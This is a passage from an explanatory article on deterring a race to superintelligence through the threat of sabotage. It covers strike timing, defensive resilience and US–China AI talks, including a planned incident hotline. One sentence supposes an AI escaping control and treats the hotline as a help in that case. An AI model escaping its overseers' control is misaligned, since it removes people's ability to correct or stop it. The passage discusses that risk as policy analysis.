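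The danger of a strike is greatest while new defences are unfinished. In the earlier example, waiting a month for more evidence stopped being worthwhile once the delay cut a strike's chance of success below about 34%. A government that saw new defences about to push the chance below that level would have reason to strike at once. Quiet, gradual improvements seem safer than a crash programme that starts at the same time as the recursion.

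Some measures avoid the conflict. Mueller thinks it is desirable to get better at identifying attackers whichever approach a state prefers, and that many forms of resilience threaten nobody. Spare transformers and off-site backups, for instance, help after an accident as well as an attack, although they wouldn't hide what a project was doing.

### Government positions and US–China talks

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected sabotage as a way to deter a race to superintelligence. Some may have secret plans. A secret plan could delay a rival's project, but it can't deter the rival unless the rival knows or suspects that the plan exists.

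Early in 2026, Mazarr judged that neither the United States nor China was thinking in terms of preventive attack. He wrote that American officials and AI executives assumed they were ahead and could stay there. He thought this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. His judgement predates the sharp acceleration that led Amodei to call for a slowdown.

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI, but mostly about issues other than AI leads. At their first official meeting on AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the Reuters investigation of how Chinese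 developers use American models.

In September 2026, around a state visit, the White House announced steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the steps in his November essay. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline with Beijing could help if an AI escaped control, or if one government suspected the other of sabotaging a training run that had failed on its own. Neither government would learn from it how far the other's AI had advanced.

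Public accounts of these exchanges don't mention any discussion of which AI projects would provoke an attack, a question MAIM's advocates want governments to settle in advance. Mazarr would include co-operation on dangers both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Red lines would be harder to discuss, because each government would have to name projects of its own that it was prepared to give up.
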